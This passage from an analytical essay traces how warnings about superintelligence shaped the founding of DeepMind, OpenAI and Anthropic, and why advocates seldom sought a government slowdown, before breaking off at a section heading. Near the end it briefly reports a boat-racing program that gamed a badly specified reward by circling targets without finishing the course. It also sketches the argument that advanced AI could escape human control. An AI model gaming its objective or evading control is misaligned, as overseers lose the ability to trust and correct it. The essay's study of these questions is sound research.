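While some donors paid to place experts in government, other people who had heard the same warnings founded and funded AI companies. Ben Landau-Taylor, an analyst of industrial economics, argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) that this was the advocates' main effect on AI, and the opposite of what they wanted. He thinks they spread the belief that superintelligence was achievable and supremely powerful, and so inspired the people who created OpenAI and its competitors.

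An attention hazard is the danger that warning about a powerful technology makes others want to build it. The warnings about AI claimed that people could build a superintelligence, that it would determine the future, and that it would probably escape control. The first two claims could also have attracted investors. Even someone who accepted all three could conclude that, if superintelligence was coming anyway, a careful person should build it first.

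Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement, including the head of MIRI at the time, why a campaign to raise awareness would help if it might inspire people to speed up the research. He recalls that both knew the argument and found that outcome plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh it. This account rests on his memory of private conversations. He admits that he expected a contest with foreign projects, like the space race, rather than the competition for profit among American companies that followed.

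He judges the advocates by their own standard. He doesn't believe AGI is close, so he isn't accusing them of bringing on a catastrophe. He compares them to environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power led to coal plants being built.

### DeepMind's investors

DeepMind is the earliest case. According to Landau-Taylor, its first investor was Peter Thiel, a Singularity Institute donor who had met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn, the most important donor in the same circle, was another early investor. If this account is right, the institute's network helped fund a company whose purpose was to build general AI. But a founder looking for investors already has a project, so the meeting may explain where DeepMind got its money but not where it got the idea. Landau-Taylor also doesn't discuss whether other investors would have funded the company instead.

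DeepMind also passed the warning on to its future critics. In *Complaint*, the filing that began his litigation against OpenAI, Musk (2024) says that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, emphasised the dangers of AI in a conversation at the SpaceX factory in 2012, and that he became increasingly worried as a result. The complaint contains one side's allegations, and Musk already owned a competing AI company when he filed it, but he had little to gain by crediting Hassabis.

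In 2013 Musk argued about the danger with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive. According to Musk, Page replied that if machines replaced humanity it would merely be "the next stage of evolution". At the end of that year Musk learned that Google meant to buy DeepMind, whose work worried him. He and the investor Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to buy the company themselves, rather than trying to stop its work. They spent an hour on a call trying to talk Hassabis out of the sale, and Musk told him that Page should not control the future of AI. They failed, and news of Google's purchase broke in January 2014.

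Google and DeepMind promised to set up an ethics board as part of the sale. More than a year later, it had not met.

### Puerto Rico

In early January 2015, FLI and CSER brought AI researchers, executives and safety advocates together at a private conference in Puerto Rico to discuss what companies like DeepMind might do to the world. Tallinn had invested in DeepMind and, according to the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, also paid for the conference.

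FLI's open letter followed on 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists DeepMind's three founders among the early signatories, along with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and several Google researchers. Because the letter called only for research, developers and their critics could both sign it without giving anything up.

Landau-Taylor considers the conference the immediate inspiration for OpenAI. He writes that Musk and the Google researcher Ilya Sutskever both signed the letter there and co-founded OpenAI months later. The order of events fits his argument, but it doesn't show what, if anything, changed their minds. The emails that came out during Musk's lawsuit are better evidence of that.

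### The emails of May and June 2015

Early in 2015 Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises start-ups, published two blog posts about the dangers of machine intelligence, reprinted in *Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*. In February he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In March he called for government regulation, which he thought would ideally slow down dangerous developers and speed up responsible ones.

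Later that month, according to Musk, Altman asked him to help draft an open letter to the US government about AI. The two started working on it and approaching influential people in the industry about signing.

On 25 May, Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and believed the answer was "almost definitely not" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). He thought that if AI was going to be developed anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and hoped to hire many of the fifty or so best people in the field. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, while the staff would earn what they might at a successful start-up. He wrote that the laboratory would obviously "comply with/aggressively support all regulation".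 Musk replied two hours later that it was "Probably worth a conversation".

Altman asked whether anybody could stop AI for good, decided that nobody could, and went straight to who should build it. He didn't ask whether governments could delay it by ten years or make developers prove that their systems were safe, although he had publicly favoured regulation less than three months earlier. A second laboratory also doesn't necessarily make the world safer just because the first is in the wrong hands. If the newcomer makes both hurry, the winner may be more trustworthy, but developers may have less time to make any system safe.

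A month later the plan had five points, which Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces. Altman wanted:

1. A mission to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement".
2. A team of seven to ten people at first.
3. Five governors, including Musk and himself, who would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious.
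4. Some involvement from Musk beyond governance, perhaps a monthly visit, or at least public support to help with recruiting.
5. A delay to the regulation letter until the laboratory was under way.

On the last point, Altman proposed to publish the letter later, with a message saying that now that they were doing this, he had "been thinking a lot about what sort of constraints the world needs". He was happy to leave Musk's name off the letter and expected more people to support it once it was out. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all."

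A charitable reading of the delay is that officials might take a request for regulation more seriously from people who were building AI than from people who only worried about it. Waiting until after the launch also meant that the letter would come from a competitor of Google, with its own research to protect and a stake in the rules, rather than from two prominent men with no AI laboratory of their own, as it would have in the spring.

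### Whether the letter ever appeared

Musk's complaint alleges that the letter on regulation Altman proposed was published on 28 October 2015, with more than 11,000 signatories, including Musk, Stephen Hawking and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. But this description matches a different letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which has the same date and 11,251 signatures on FLI's website. That letter came from the Puerto Rico conference, and Galef (2015) announced it for FLI in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* two months before Altman proposed his.

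The complaint therefore seems to confuse the two letters. Altman and Musk do not appear to have published a letter calling for regulation in October 2015 or later, though an unpublished draft could exist.

It is also unclear how much restraint the letter was meant to request. Hassabis heard about it in April and wrote to Musk, who defended regulation, arguing that "If done well, it may very well accelerate AI in the long term". Musk reasoned that without oversight to reassure the public, an AI might do great harm and lead governments to ban the research. He may have chosen that argument to suit a developer. But if he meant it, he was asking for regulation to protect AI development (step 3 on the scale of requests), not for a slowdown.

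The letter probably would not have changed American policy, given how the White House answered such fears the next year. But it would have given the government a public demand for rules from two prominent men in the technology industry, a year before its consultation.

Five days after writing to Musk, Hassabis announced the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board. He asked Musk to join the board, and Musk offered SpaceX as the venue. After the meeting, Musk decided that the board was a façade intended to slow down any regulation of AI. The timing fits his suspicion, but Google had promised the board when it bought DeepMind, so the meeting was overdue regardless of what Hassabis had heard about a letter. Musk also wrote this account nine years after the meeting.

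### Fear as a reason to hurry

By the autumn the founders were designing their own safeguards. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes an October email in which Altman suggested that he and Musk be the first members of a Safety Board, the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he planned bylaws that would require the directors' consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. These rules would have restrained only OpenAI, and the people running it would have enforced them.

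Musk's own motive is clearest in another email from November, in which he explained why he would give the laboratory time that he owed to SpaceX and Tesla. If he really believed that AI was potentially the biggest near-term threat to human existence, he wrote, "then action should follow belief". This was a private email about names and salaries, so he had no public to impress. It is the best evidence in the record for Landau-Taylor's theory, because it shows Musk founding an AI laboratory out of fear of AI.

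OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015. Fortune (2015) reported that its backers would spend up to $1 billion, though slowly at first. Competition for staff began at once. Musk alleges that DeepMind made increasingly lavish offers to people OpenAI wanted to hire, and in February 2016 he told his co-founders to pay whatever was necessary or "get whipped by Deepmind". He gave more than $15 million that year and nearly $20 million the next.

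He knew that OpenAI might do harm despite its aims. In April 2016 he asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, to sell OpenAI one of the first units of a new Nvidia supercomputer. He described OpenAI as a nonprofit trying to develop safe AGI, "and hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

By December he regretted that OpenAI was a nonprofit, because the "sense of urgency is not as high". The Verge also documents that in January 2018 he told the others that OpenAI faced certain failure against Google without "immediate and dramatic action". The researcher Andrej Karpathy agreed, and added that a laboratory that couldn't compete but kept publishing its work might make things worse, since Google could copy every advance for free. OpenAI's founders had justified the project by the danger of Google's lead, and within little more than two years they were discussing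 how to make it go faster.

### A board seat, and Anthropic

In 2017 Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI, according to Landau-Taylor, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy feared advanced AI, yet its grant to a company building it was eight times what it gave that year to MIRI, the oldest organisation studying how to control such AI.

The grant's defenders can argue that it bought influence. An early test came that September, when the founders were discussing a for-profit company. Altman told Shivon Zilis, a close associate of Musk, that Karnofsky was "irked" by the idea and might have offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Zilis's note records Altman's account of Karnofsky's view, so it is weak evidence of what Karnofsky offered. OpenAI still created a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019.

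Landau-Taylor also writes that from 2015 laboratory leaders spoke and recruited at effective altruism conferences with the backing of the movement's leaders, and that this became contentious only in 2022. He thinks this recruiting supplied a substantial fraction of the laboratories' best researchers, but he gives no count. The number matters because a few talented people could make a large difference in a field this small, or none if others would have filled the same jobs.

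In 2021 Dario Amodei, who had advised GiveWell, and his sister Daniela left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, citing ideas about alignment. Landau-Taylor stresses their close ties to Karnofsky, who was Daniela's husband and had been Dario's roommate. Anthropic soon received $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, then effective altruism's second-largest donor. Karnofsky gave up his OpenAI board seat over the conflict of interest, and his former employee Helen Toner took it. Two years later she joined in the board's failed attempt to remove Altman.

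Anthropic fits the theory well in one respect, because its founders said they started it out of concern about safety. But the Amodeis were already working on advanced AI at OpenAI, so their departure may have added a competitor without adding many people to the field.

### What executives agreed to

The companies accepted some of the advocates' language. Hassabis and Musk were among those who endorsed the Asilomar principles in 2017. One of the principles calls for precautions against catastrophic risks "commensurate with their expected impact". Conn (2017) asked six researchers and philosophers about it in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*

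Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, asked whether "commensurate" in the principle referred to a disaster's likelihood, its severity, or the two multiplied together. He distrusted the multiplication because a large enough disaster can dominate the calculation even when its probability is one in a hundred million. MIRI's Nate Soares called the principle too vague. He thought attention should go where it would be most useful, which isn't always where the risk is largest. He proposed a version requiring "extraordinary care" from the developers of general AI, and enough trust among them that nobody felt pressure to rush. Although this would require developers to cooperate, he did not call for anyone to set limits on them.

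OpenAI's charter followed in April 2018. The draft that Altman sent to Musk stated that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and committed OpenAI to avoiding uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. The published charter added that if another careful project whose values OpenAI shared came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it.

No other developer's promise in this period came as close to a slowdown. OpenAI would have left the race if a careful enough rival had come close enough to building AGI, but OpenAI kept the power to decide whether a rival qualified. Its charter also committed it to staying at the forefront of AI capabilities, because it thought a laboratory that fell behind would have little influence over how AGI turned out. That belief gave a safety-minded company a continuing reason to keep up with less cautious ones.

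### Would it have happened anyway?

Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was attracting large investments before Musk and Altman met to discuss it. In 2012 such a network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and large technology companies began to compete for the few researchers who understood the method. The companies wanted better search, translation and advertising, so they had reason to invest in AI without any warning from philosophers, and Page dismissed the warning he heard from Musk.

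OpenAI had far less hardware than Google or Facebook. In emails that OpenAI (2024) released during the litigation, Sutskever estimated in July 2017 that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, later testified that Google was by far the dominant player in machine learning around 2015, PC Gamer reported. Most of this hardware would still have existed if the advocates had persuaded nobody.

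These numbers don't show how the companies would have used the money without the warnings. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and at first used it for translation. OpenAI trained transformers on huge amounts of general text, made each version larger, and released the product that began the boom. A laboratory with few chips can still make a technology arrive sooner if it is the first to commit to the right method. The money already in the field is a good reason to think that AI would have advanced without the warnings, but not that it would have advanced as fast.

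Other defenders of the companies' founders point to what insiders accomplished. Safety research on large systems requires access to them, which few universities could afford. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a method for teaching a machine a goal that is hard to write down. A person watches pairs of short clips of the machine's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program learns to predict these choices, and the machine trains to get high scores from that program. With about 900 such judgements, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

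This was real progress on the problem of badly specified goals that had worried Wiener in 1960. It also proved commercially useful when OpenAI later applied the method to its language models, helping make ChatGPT pleasant enough that millions of people used it. Safety work of this kind can speed up the technology it is meant to make safer, so it is hard to count as either a gain or a loss for safety.

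Anthropic is a clearer example of restraint. The company has said that it trained a first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Outsiders could not have made that choice. But OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so the public still got a capable chatbot that year. Slowing the whole field depends on all the leading companies, a problem that researchers have studied with formal models of technology races.

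### Telling inspiration from association

Nearly everybody in AI knew some of the same people by 2015, so a shared conference or investor is weak evidence that the warnings inspired somebody. A historian would want to see that the person encountered the argument, then changed their mind, then made a decision and attributed it to the argument at the time, preferably in private. Musk nearly meets this standard. He heard the argument from Hassabis in 2012, tried to buy DeepMind the next year, and told Altman in 2015 that people should act on their beliefs.

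Altman's motives are harder to determine. He wrote publicly about the risk of extinction before he proposed a laboratory, but the reason he gave Musk was that somebody other than Google should develop advanced AI first, and Musk was known to be worried about Google. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?", and asked how it connected to his political goals. They had worked with him for nearly two years and still couldn't tell, so his blog posts can't settle the question. For DeepMind, letters or notes from Thiel and Tallinn explaining why they invested would be useful evidence.

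Even if the warnings motivated people to found these companies, somebody else might have done the same thing a little later. Musk claims that OpenAI would very probably never have got started without him, but he was arguing in a lawsuit that OpenAI owed him a great deal, which gave him a strong reason to think so. Better evidence would come from laboratories whose leaders had ignored the warnings. If internal records showed that Google or Facebook had been about to train and release a comparable chatbot, the founding of OpenAI would have made little difference to when the boom began. If they had no such plans, it could have brought the boom forward by years. Interviewers could also ask researchers what first drew them to each laboratory and what they would have done otherwise.

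The trend in computing power gives the sceptics some support. The steep growth that Brockman described to Congress began around 2012, roughly three years before OpenAI was founded. But a total for the whole period can't show whether growth sped up after 2015, and DeepMind, which had early funding from the advocates' circle, ran some of the largest experiments.

Even if the warnings were proven to have sped up AI, that would explain only part of the advocates' failure. Governments could have slowed these companies regardless of who had inspired their founders. Landau-Taylor's theory explains the speed of the technology and why one request to Washington was postponed by the people making it. Explaining why officials heard so few other requests requires looking at what the rest of the advocates were willing to ask for.

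## The view that advocates seldom asked for a slowdown

On 22 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts published the essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She wrote that strategies to "actively slow down AI progress" had "historically been dismissed and ignored" (Grace, 2022). By her account, people in her circle who feared that AI might kill everyone had worked for a decade and a half on designing a superintelligence good enough to trust with the world, but hardly anyone had worked on stopping people from building a dangerous one.

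Grace objected to a double standard. Her friends put enormous effort into very difficult technical research, but when somebody proposed slowing AI, they treated the difficulty of getting many people to cooperate as a reason to drop the subject. She did not think cooperation was obviously the harder problem. She had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI, but her first guess was "probably", and she wanted people to think about it before ruling it out.

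If Grace was right, governments did not slow AI partly because almost nobody asked them to. The public record supports this. MIRI advised the White House against broad regulation in 2016, and Musk urged American governors to act a year later but named no specific measure. Grace's evidence came from private conversations. She called it a "one-person window" into a large community and acknowledged that people in Washington might have been having different discussions.

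### What Grace counted as slowing

Her definition was broad. Any of three changes would qualify:

1. AI progress becomes slower in general, for example because funding falls.
2. People and money move from work that leads more directly to dangerous systems into other work.
3. Developers halt some kinds of work until they can be highly confident that it is safe, which for some systems might mean for ever.

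Advocates had considered parts of this under other names, such as differential technological development, which overlaps with the second change. Many tried not to speed AI up themselves, and some thought developers might coordinate to slow down later, such as when a dangerous system was ready for release. Grace complained that almost nobody worked on slowing AI right away, or was willing to call it that.

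Many of the methods she had in mind were undramatic. Campaigners could urge laboratories to agree on when to pause a release, persuade funders to move their grants, or ask governments to restrict the supply of chips. Journals could confirm that a researcher had made a discovery without publishing the details.

### The near-taboo

Grace agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject. She suspected that the words "slowing down AI" made people think of sabotage and terrorism, or of an impossible agreement among every country, and that they dropped the thought as soon as they could. She had also noticed less high-minded motives. Some people disliked sounding like Luddites, while others found building a mind too interesting to oppose or hoped that AI would arrive in time to lengthen their own lives.

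The blogger Scott Alexander described the social side of this in his August 2022 essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*. In the opening, reproduced by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), he imagined oil companies and environmental activists as a single "fossil fuel community" who all go to the same parties. He thought AI safety worked like this, since two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies advancing AI. But he wrote that many people in AI safety believed their best chance was to delay superintelligence until somebody knew how to align it.

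The essay then surveyed the arguments against acting on that belief, and some readers cited it as a case against slowing AI, though Alexander had not meant it that way. In September 2022, he described *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* as "an overview of different opinions", according to its archive page. In March 2023, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268*, he asked people to stop using him as an authority and wrote of slowing AI, "I'm not against it".

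He also said he wrote the essay because every few weeks somebody had been publishing a call to slow AI "with no specifics, everyone agreed with them, and nothing got done". This complicates Grace's account, because a subject that comes up so often isn't taboo in the ordinary sense. Both accounts can be true if people were willing to endorse a slowdown in general but nobody worked on turning it into a proposal. Governor Ducey had made a similar complaint to Musk in 2017.

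The evidence that advocates avoided criticising the companies is firmer. Richard Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021. In *What just happened?* (2026), he recalls very few public discussions before ChatGPT of why alignment researchers did not challenge the AI companies. When he recently reread one, he found he had strongly downvoted it, and he thinks he did so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. He is reconstructing his motive years later, but the vote is on record, and he gains nothing by admitting to it.

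### Who would slow down first

The first argument in Alexander's overview, as Grace summarises it, was that a campaign would slow the wrong developers. Advocates had the most influence in the United States and over companies whose leaders already worried about safety. Those developers would slow down first, so more reckless ones would reach superintelligence before them and decide whose values it served.

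If OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic agreed to halt their work, nobody else would have to stop, which is a good argument against relying on voluntary restraint. The essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* contrasts such an agreement with government enforcement, which applies to everyone, or at least to a large group not selected for concern about AI risk. Advocates who feared handicapping careful developers therefore had a reason to ask for laws, but few of them did. A national law would still not bind foreign developers, and a badly drafted one might miss a company that described its systems as ordinary tools.

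Grace also questioned whether a careful developer should worry about losing the race. In her simple model, two developers divide their effort between safety and speed, and half of one developer's safety work also benefits the other. In one example, an unaligned AGI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and the rival puts no effort into safety. A developer has an even chance of finishing first if it also ignores safety, and no chance if it works only on safety. It should still choose safety, because its research gets the rival's system halfway to being safe, which is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe one. Grace thought the model was probably not very good, and other plausible numbers favour racing, but she offered it to show that the choice is less obvious than people assumed.

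### Friends in the laboratories

Advocates also worried about losing the goodwill of the people building AI, who could choose whether to use safety researchers' results. The researcher Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, expected regulation to fail because nearly everyone likes research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He thought the attempt would also make AI researchers see the safety community as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

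Grace answered that many AI researchers shared the concern. The median researcher in surveys gave AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity, so some might welcome caution. She also disliked calling a campaign for slower progress a "defection" from cooperation with the companies. The companies might well punish critics, but this did not make it wrong to criticise them.

Her most damaging reply was that even if safety researchers needed to stay on good terms with the laboratories, people outside their community could have lobbied for a slowdown. An environmental movement can include both scientists who advise an oil company and activists who picket it. Before 2022, AI safety had many advisers but almost no activists, so the case for a slowdown was left to people whose work, and sometimes whose salaries, depended on the companies that would have had to slow down.

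### Alarming governments

A commenter on an earlier part of *What just happened?* thinks that drawing attention to AGI will inevitably make some people race towards it, and those people might include officials. Musk had reacted to warnings about AI by helping to found a laboratory, and a government has far more money than he does, so this attention hazard was a serious reason for caution.

But warning policymakers about advanced AI already risks making them more enthusiastic about it, and asking for restraint adds little to that risk. MIRI and FHI told the White House about superintelligence in 2016 without asking for restraint, so they took most of the risk without the possible benefit. It is also unclear how much enthusiasm a warning could have added. The National Science and Technology Council set superintelligence aside and called for more AI research in the same document, so its interest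 in AI did not depend on the advocates' fears.

A related worry was that officials would write bad rules. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) warned that during a rapid transition governments might rush through ill-conceived regulation, while well-conceived regulation might fail to keep up. Three years earlier, GiveWell had called it premature to advocate regulation. Grace thought bad rules were less of a concern if the aim was only to slow AI development, because it takes much less knowledge to stop a car from working than to make it run. Ignorant rules often slow industries, usually by accident.

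Her reply suits someone who wants less AI work of every kind, but someone who wants to restrict only dangerous systems needs a rule for identifying them. A clumsy law might delay hospital software and leave the largest experiments alone. In 2016 it was hard to say what such a rule would measure. By June 2018 computing power was at least one candidate, since Brockman had shown Congress how fast its use in the largest training runs was growing. A government could have required developers to report how much they used, or limited it. Brockman recommended measuring progress, and the advocates did not take up the idea of a limit.

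### Whether delay makes progress more abrupt

Some researchers thought slower progress might be more dangerous. Progress in AI depends on several inputs, including computer chips, money and better methods. If a restriction holds back one input while the others accumulate, developers may advance very quickly once it is lifted. Advocates call the accumulated potential an overhang. Suppose the computing power a fixed budget can buy doubles every two years. After an eight-year pause, the same budget would buy 16 times as much, and safety researchers might have little time to study the systems that followed.

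Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI, applied the same reasoning to spending. In passages that Ngo quotes, Christiano argues that slowing the growth of AI models now leads to faster growth later, from a lower level of spending. He would prefer that training a transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because the more developers already spend, the harder it is for anyone to multiply that amount suddenly.

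Ngo finds this sort of reasoning too convenient. The simplest assumption is that progress takes time, so work done earlier lets people do more later. Slowing one input reduces danger later only if some other input can't be hurried. Some people argued for speeding up algorithmic progress, others for more investment or wider public understanding, and each assumed that another limit would hold. Together, their arguments left almost no limit in place. Chip supply was the best remaining candidate, but Ngo points to the enormous investment in AI by 2025 as a sign that even hardware was less fixed than people had assumed.

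Ngo also remembers Sam Altman arguing, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the overhang of computing power. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power that Altman had treated as fixed.

An overhang could still occur if a law restricted training but let chips pile up, since capabilities could jump when the law lapsed. The danger would be smaller if the law also covered chips, or if safety researchers used the pause well. Ngo doesn't show that anyone decided against lobbying a government for fear of an overhang. The passages he quotes defend work on language models, so they are better evidence of how researchers justified joining the companies than of why advocates said so little to officials.

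### Why technical work looked easier

Many advocates put their effort into technical research because they thought it was more likely to succeed. Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, says in the discussion of Ngo's essay that around 2013 MIRI planned to build a self-improving Friendly AI itself, with a small team. Ngo suspects that Dai is overstating this. But if the plan was even partly serious, MIRI thought such a team might do something harder than anything a government has tried, yet considered an enforceable treaty very difficult.

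Advocates seldom asked for a slowdown partly because it would fail if any capable developer ignored it, whereas a technical solution might require only one brilliant team. In "AGI Ruin", which Grace quotes, Yudkowsky argued that the necessary chips were everywhere and that better algorithms were constantly being published. He expected five other developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the leading developer gaining that ability. In his view, if the leaders all held back, they would only postpone the deadline for finding a solution.

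Grace thought delaying AI development by even a year or two could be very valuable. Safety research would continue in the meantime. Relations between countries might improve, and public opinion might change as quickly as it did in February 2020, as the coronavirus spread. A short delay could also give people time to win a longer one. She noticed a habit of treating anything short of a permanent halt as worthless, including a rule that missed one dangerous project.

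Differential technological development seemed to offer a way around the dispute. If researchers made safety advance faster than dangerous capabilities, they could reduce the risk without asking anybody to stop. In practice, advocates promoted protective work but mostly left out the strategy's other half, which was to hold back dangerous work. The strategy also required telling the two kinds of work apart, which proved hard.

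One example is WebGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model that could browse the internet. Ngo recalls the researcher John Schulman defending it in 2021 as alignment work, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

Christiano has argued that the alignment researchers' main contribution to ChatGPT, training on human feedback, made little difference because good examples of dialogue would have worked almost as well. Ngo disputes this, citing a comparison OpenAI published for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT also trained on human feedback. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of an older model more than 100 times as large. This shows that feedback made the model much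 more pleasant to use, but it can't show how long OpenAI would have taken to find a substitute.

### People who might die waiting

Some advocates did not want to delay AI. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn tried to identify policies that people with very different values should favour if superintelligence were coming. One was "expeditious progress", which included bringing useful AI products to the public quickly. They also wanted safety techniques that worked "without excessive cost, delay, or performance penalty".

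They reasoned partly that superintelligence might soon lead to medicine that could hold off ageing almost indefinitely. For people who care a lot about their own or their family's survival, it could then matter a great deal whether AI came in time. The philosopher Nick Beckstead made another case for speed in 2015. He suggested that advanced AI could help with other threats to humanity, so if it came sooner and people survived its arrival, the world would spend less time exposed to those threats.

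The prospect of longer lives is a strong reason to hurry towards superintelligence only if an extra year would do very little for safety. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. Even on the generous assumption that a safe superintelligence would have saved them all, someone who cared only about people now living should accept a year's delay if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Someone who also cared about future generations should accept the delay for a smaller reduction.

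Bostrom and colleagues allowed for restraint. They wanted governments to be able to impose drastic measures, including strict suppression of dangerous technology, if a failure of global coordination would otherwise lead to catastrophe. They also pointed out that a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who had never heard of AI would share the risk without consenting to it. They concluded that she should receive a fair share of the benefits, not that developers should wait.

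### A field unsure what to ask for

A survey of specialists by the think tank Rethink Priorities provides a more systematic check on Grace's impressions. The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* ran in October and November 2022, just before the generative AI boom. It went to 229 people who the think tank believed were knowledgeable about governing AI for the sake of humanity's long-term future, and 107 of them (47 per cent) replied. An intermediate goal was more specific than reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, but less specific than a particular project. In global health, an example would be developing a cheaper malaria vaccine.

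Rethink Priorities surveyed specialists about overall strategies, funding for 53 goals, and the size and timing of the risk. Its public announcements contain no results, including on slowing AI. Readers at first had to request access to a folder, and a sharing policy governed what they could pass on. The public material therefore doesn't show whether most specialists opposed a slowdown, privately favoured one, or had never thought about it. The respondents also weren't a random sample, and the 122 people who didn't reply may have held different views.

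Rethink Priorities described a lack of "strategic clarity" as a key bottleneck for the field. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, had been funding AI safety for years. Seven years after Musk's gift to FLI, it commissioned the survey project to help people work out which goals were worth pursuing. Such uncertainty can keep people from lobbying for a slowdown, even if they feel no taboo and have no friends in AI labs, because they fear that the wrong request would do harm.

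### Why some advocates changed course

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and adopted three objectives. The first was to make major governments more likely to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of careless hands. The second was to explain the danger to a broad audience. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it particularly wanted to speak up where doing so might make an important consideration normal to discuss, which suggests that Grace was right about the near-taboo.

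MIRI said it made the change because it saw a "glimmer of hope". Governments now seemed more likely to pass meaningful regulations, although public opinion would have to shift further. MIRI did not say that it had been wrong about overhangs or about friendship with the companies, which suggests that it had kept quiet mainly because it expected governments to refuse. The work was new to MIRI, and in its 2025 fundraiser staff described publishing and publicising a book as something they had never tried before.

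In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a 2025 report that predicted dire outcomes from AI, also called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to be ready. Newer organisations such as PauseAI and ControlAI take their case directly to politicians. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an account of a PauseAI conference, describes the group's strategy, which includes nonviolence and lobbying for a treaty, as more reasonable than expected. Grace had noticed the same false expectation in 2022, when people heard "slow down" and thought of terrorism.

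### The people who did ask

Some people did ask for restraint before the boom but failed to get it, which counts against this view. Critics dismissed Bill Joy's plan as unrealistic, Musk failed to persuade the governors, and the European expert group dropped Metzinger's red lines.

These cases are consistent with requests for a slowdown having been rare. Joy wrote a magazine essay and Musk gave a speech, but neither gave officials a bill to vote on. Metzinger's red lines were more specific, but they dealt mainly with weapons and surveillance. No organisation with a staff and a budget spent those years lobbying a legislature to slow AI because of extinction risk. Governments refused a few vague or different requests, which doesn't show how they would have responded to a precise request for a slowdown.

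The advocates' silence explains less if MIRI stayed quiet because it expected governments to refuse. If that forecast was correct, the governments were the real obstacle, and a louder campaign would have changed little. If it was wrong, advocates missed a chance to persuade them. Advocates also overlooked that a request can help even if governments refuse it. If MIRI had asked for restraint in 2016, the White House would have found it harder to report a consensus against broad regulation.

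## The view that the evidence of the time did not justify a slowdown

An official who asked AI researchers in 2016 whether machines might soon escape human control would mostly have heard that the problem was not urgent. If that advice was sound, officials who followed it acted reasonably, and the lack of a slowdown needs little explanation. A slowdown would have meant giving up real benefits to avoid a danger that nobody had observed.

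Sceptics first pointed out that each AI system of the time did only one kind of task. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016, could not play chess or read a sentence. No accepted theory explained how to get from such programs to AGI. The argument that humans could lose control of AI concerned agents that plan far ahead and model the people around them, and no laboratory had built such an agent.

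Experiments had confirmed only a small part of that argument. In December 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing game. The boat circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets again and again, and never finished the course, because the game gave points for hitting targets but not for finishing. This was a real case of a badly specified goal, but the program had no information about people and no way to stop them from switching it off.

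The psychologist Steven Pinker made the sceptics' point clumsily in 2018, when he said that if Elon Musk were serious about the threat from AI, he would stop building self-driving cars. Musk replied that Pinker didn't understand the difference between narrow and general AI, as Morris (2018) reported in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat*. Musk was right about the difference, but it also helped the sceptics, because general AI did not exist and Pinker could only cite narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

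### Two expert panels

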